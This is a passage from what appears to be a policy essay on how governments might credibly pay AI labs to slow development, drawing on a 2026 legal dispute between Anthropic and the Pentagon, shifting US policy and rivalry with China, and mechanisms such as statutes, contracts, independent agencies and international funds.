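Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required deception or an intent to subvert. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying the Secretary and being called a threat to national security. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing.

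The government has a good argument that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces operate. The district court accepted that the department could choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help with the change. It is harder to explain why the department did not simply end the contract, which was worth at most about $100 million a year, roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of what Anthropic now spends a year on computing power and infrastructure. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic gave the court evidence that the label could lead to far larger losses, with cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

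A lab that takes public money therefore has to consider what the government can do to it outside the contract. The penalty in a restraint contract might keep the lab moving slowly, but a threat like Hegseth's could push it to speed up. A court might eventually rule for the lab, but several generations of models could be released before then.

The dispute is also unusually good evidence about Anthropic. It kept these two restrictions at great expense, whereas it rewrote its commitment to pause before the harder requirements took effect. The government found another supplier at once, however, because OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In this market, one lab's restraint gave a rival more business, as when choices are strategic substitutes. (Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in a personal capacity.)

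The dispute differs from a subsidy because Anthropic imposed its restrictions on a customer that did not want them, while a government that paid a lab to go slowly would, at least at first, want the slower pace. The dispute is most relevant to what would happen later if new officials wanted the lab to speed up.

### Changes of mind and rivalry with China

The administration's attitude to Anthropic changed repeatedly during 2026, without a change of president.

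| Date | What the government did |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products |
| 17 April | White House officials discussed collaborating with Amodei on Claude Mythos Preview |
| June | The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models |
| About 1 July | The Commerce Department removed export controls on Anthropic |
| 27 September | Trump had dinner with Amodei, two days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic |
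| 29 September | Trump and Amodei both signed the White House Accord |

General policy also changed. Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump told officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI, as Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. In June 2026 he signed an order that brought back a form of safety review. The order gave the government 30 days to examine new frontier models, down from 90 in a draft. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* quotes a consultant who attributes Trump's delay in signing the stricter version to objections from industry, including Sacks.

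These reversals don't all favour speed. The Center for American Progress reports that the export controls forced Fable and Mythos out of public access, and calls this use of the controls unprecedented. The government was evidently willing to hold back a product that frightened it, but the controls did not stop Anthropic from developing its next model. The Center also reports that the administration finished a voluntary framework for frontier developers in August but declined to publish it, so rivals cannot base their plans on its terms.

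A presidential memorandum of 5 June has since given military users more protection by limiting vendors' freedom to interrupt or modify models in national security work. According to a summary from Fudan University, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, links this limit to the Anthropic dispute.

Competition with China is the government's strongest reason to stop backing a lab that moves slowly. In early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart on AI governance. If Chinese developers don't slow down, a US subsidy for waiting also shortens American labs' lead. Each government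 might instead subsidise speed, as both do in the trade model, and end up worse off.

The size of a country's lead in AI limits how long a delay its government can credibly promise. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and the government will not let the lead fall below two months. Domestic rivals would believe a contract for a four-month delay, but they would expect the government to cancel a twelve-month one if Chinese labs kept going. The government could write this exit into the contract, releasing the lab if a foreign developer came within two months of American labs. This narrower promise would be easier to believe because keeping it would never require the government to act against what it saw as the national interest. However, someone would have to measure the gap, and the lab would have a reason to exaggerate how close the foreign developer was.

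### Ways to bind a government

A president can quickly withdraw an executive order. A statute is harder to undo, since both houses of Congress have to vote to repeal it and the president has to agree or be overridden. But one Congress cannot stop a later one from changing the law, and a statute is only possible if Congress wants the policy. If it did, it could pass a speed limit for every lab, like the one Amodei has proposed, instead of paying one lab to move slowly.

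A contract can make it expensive for the government to back out. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, American regulators persuaded healthy institutions to take over failing ones by promising the buyers favourable accounting treatment. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its promises. A lab that had turned away customers in return for public money could seek a similar remedy, though the institutions waited seven years for that ruling. Its contract would have to differ from ordinary federal procurement contracts, which usually let the government cancel at will without paying the supplier's expected profit on the remaining work.

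Contract law protects the lab if the government stops paying. But the lab and the government could agree to rewrite the contract, and the law would not protect the lab's rivals from that unless a third party had a claim under it.

Congress can also set money aside for many years at once. Under Project BioShield, which began in 2004, it provided about $5.6 billion over ten years for medicines against biological and other attacks, so that companies would trust the government to buy what they developed. The money made that promise more believable, but later Congresses moved part of it to other uses. Presidents may also withhold money that Congress has approved, as the Trump administration did with foreign aid in 2025.

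An independent agency modeled on a central bank could run the contract. Governments made central banks independent partly because politicians are tempted to promise low inflation and then stimulate the economy before an election. The economist Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that a government might benefit from appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Similarly, it could put officials who worry about catastrophe more than most voters do in charge of lab contracts. These officials would need secure jobs and their own agency budget. In 2025 Trump dismissed members of several independent agencies despite laws that restricted their removal, so a rival lab would have reason to doubt that such officials would keep their jobs.

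An international fund would make it harder for any one government to withdraw the money. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation, which began in 2006, shows how this can work. Donor governments signed legally binding pledges to pay for vaccines over periods of up to about 20 years. The fund sold bonds backed by those pledges and could spend the proceeds at once. A new government in a donor country still owed the money, and bondholders had a reason to insist that it pay.

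Such a fund could pay several labs to move slowly and collect from any that broke their pledges. If releasing a lab from its pledge required every member government's consent, the United States could not quietly waive the terms for an American lab. The other members would have reason to refuse, since they would share the danger of a faster race but receive little of the profit. The fund would need to be very large to matter to companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year. The United States would also have to tolerate the fund, because Washington could threaten a lab with exclusion from federal work, or with the Defense Production Act, if it thought foreign governments were paying the lab to fall behind China.
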